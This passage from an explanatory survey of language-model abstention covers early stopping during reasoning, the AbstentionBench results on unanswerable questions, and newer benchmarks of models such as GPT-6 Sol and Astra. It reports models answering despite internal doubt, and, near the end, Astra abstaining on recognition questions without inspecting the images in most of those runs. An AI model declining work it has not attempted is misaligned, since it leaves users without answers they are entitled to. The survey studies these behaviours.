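The method's guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. If the model repeats an answer 90% of the time but only 70% of those answers are right, the reported confidence will be 90%, which is 20 points too high. The tests used mathematics and general-knowledge questions with known answers, so they too measured only the first kind of failure.

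### Stopping during reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a wrong answer can take thousands of words. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, stop the model as soon as success looks unlikely:

1. Run the model on training problems and mark each final answer right or wrong.
2. Train a small network to predict that mark from the model's internal state after every token, a word or part of a word.
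3. On a new problem, update the predicted chance of success after each token.
4. Stop and abstain when it falls below a threshold r, the value of handing the problem to someone else.

They tested this on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems. The table gives selective accuracy at 10% coverage.

| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Best comparison method | Stopping during reasoning |
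|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The improvement is large, but Phi-3 now solves only 6.4% of all the problems, compared with 16% when it answers everything. At this coverage, the method saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone.

Stopping early can also be a mistake. Suppose r is 0.4 and the chance of success is currently 0.3, but the next step will reveal whether it is 0.6 or 0, with both equally likely. The rule stops now and earns 0.4. Waiting one step and then deciding earns 0.6 half the time and 0.4 otherwise, or 0.5 on average. Davidov and colleagues include this loss in their theory and prove that the rule beats a decision at a fixed point when poor attempts cannot recover before that point.

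### Questions without an answer

If a question has no answer, it is unclear what it means to predict that a model's answer will match the answer key. One solution is to make "not enough evidence" a possible answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* does this for scientific claims, and its method can then withhold any label, including that one, when a confidence score is below a threshold. But the score is the difference between the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it. If no evidence bears on the claim, the score is close to zero, so the method withholds "not enough evidence" in the cases where that label is most clearly right.

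Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built the broadest test of this second failure, *AbstentionBench*. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others lack necessary facts, leave the user's intention unclear or have gone out of date. The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems.

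The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and pointing out missing information counted as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had checked. Three results stand out:

- Size hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.
- Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models from which their developers had built them.
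- Giving one reasoning model more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, while its abstention stayed level or got worse.

The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but the models still fail to abstain. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, so part of the problem is that models answer even when their reasoning or internal states indicate doubt.

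The out-of-date questions don't fit the second kind of failure well. Someone can answer them, but the right answer has changed since the model's training ended. A question about the current holder of a sporting record looks the same before and after the record is broken, so a detector that compares questions with the training text would miss the change. *To Adapt or to Annotate* calls a change in the answers alone "label shift".

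### Newer models

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and tests of newer ones have had mixed results. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 robot instructions paired with images. On average, six models abstained 41.3% of the time when the requested object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when an instruction could refer to several objects. Within the GPT 5.4 family, as in AbstentionBench, model size made little difference to abstention and more reasoning reduced it.

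*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong answer replacing it. When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, both OpenAI models. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 for Astra. A model's abstention rate depended far more on its general tendency to abstain than on whether the right answer was among the options.

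The newest models did much better in *EarthRecord* (2026), a test with satellite images. On 12 questions with insufficient evidence, ten models each abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five. The first kind of failure also appeared in the test, among 41 answerable questions that required a map. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, with three runs per question.

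| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |

Astra was right in 98% of the runs in which it answered and Sol in 78%, but they answered in very different shares of their runs. If abstentions earn nothing and wrong answers carry no penalty, Sol scores much higher. Astra scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.6 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 61%. Astra's caution may also have been partly a lack of effort. It had not looked at any images in 95% of the runs where it abstained on recognition questions, the larger group that includes these 41.
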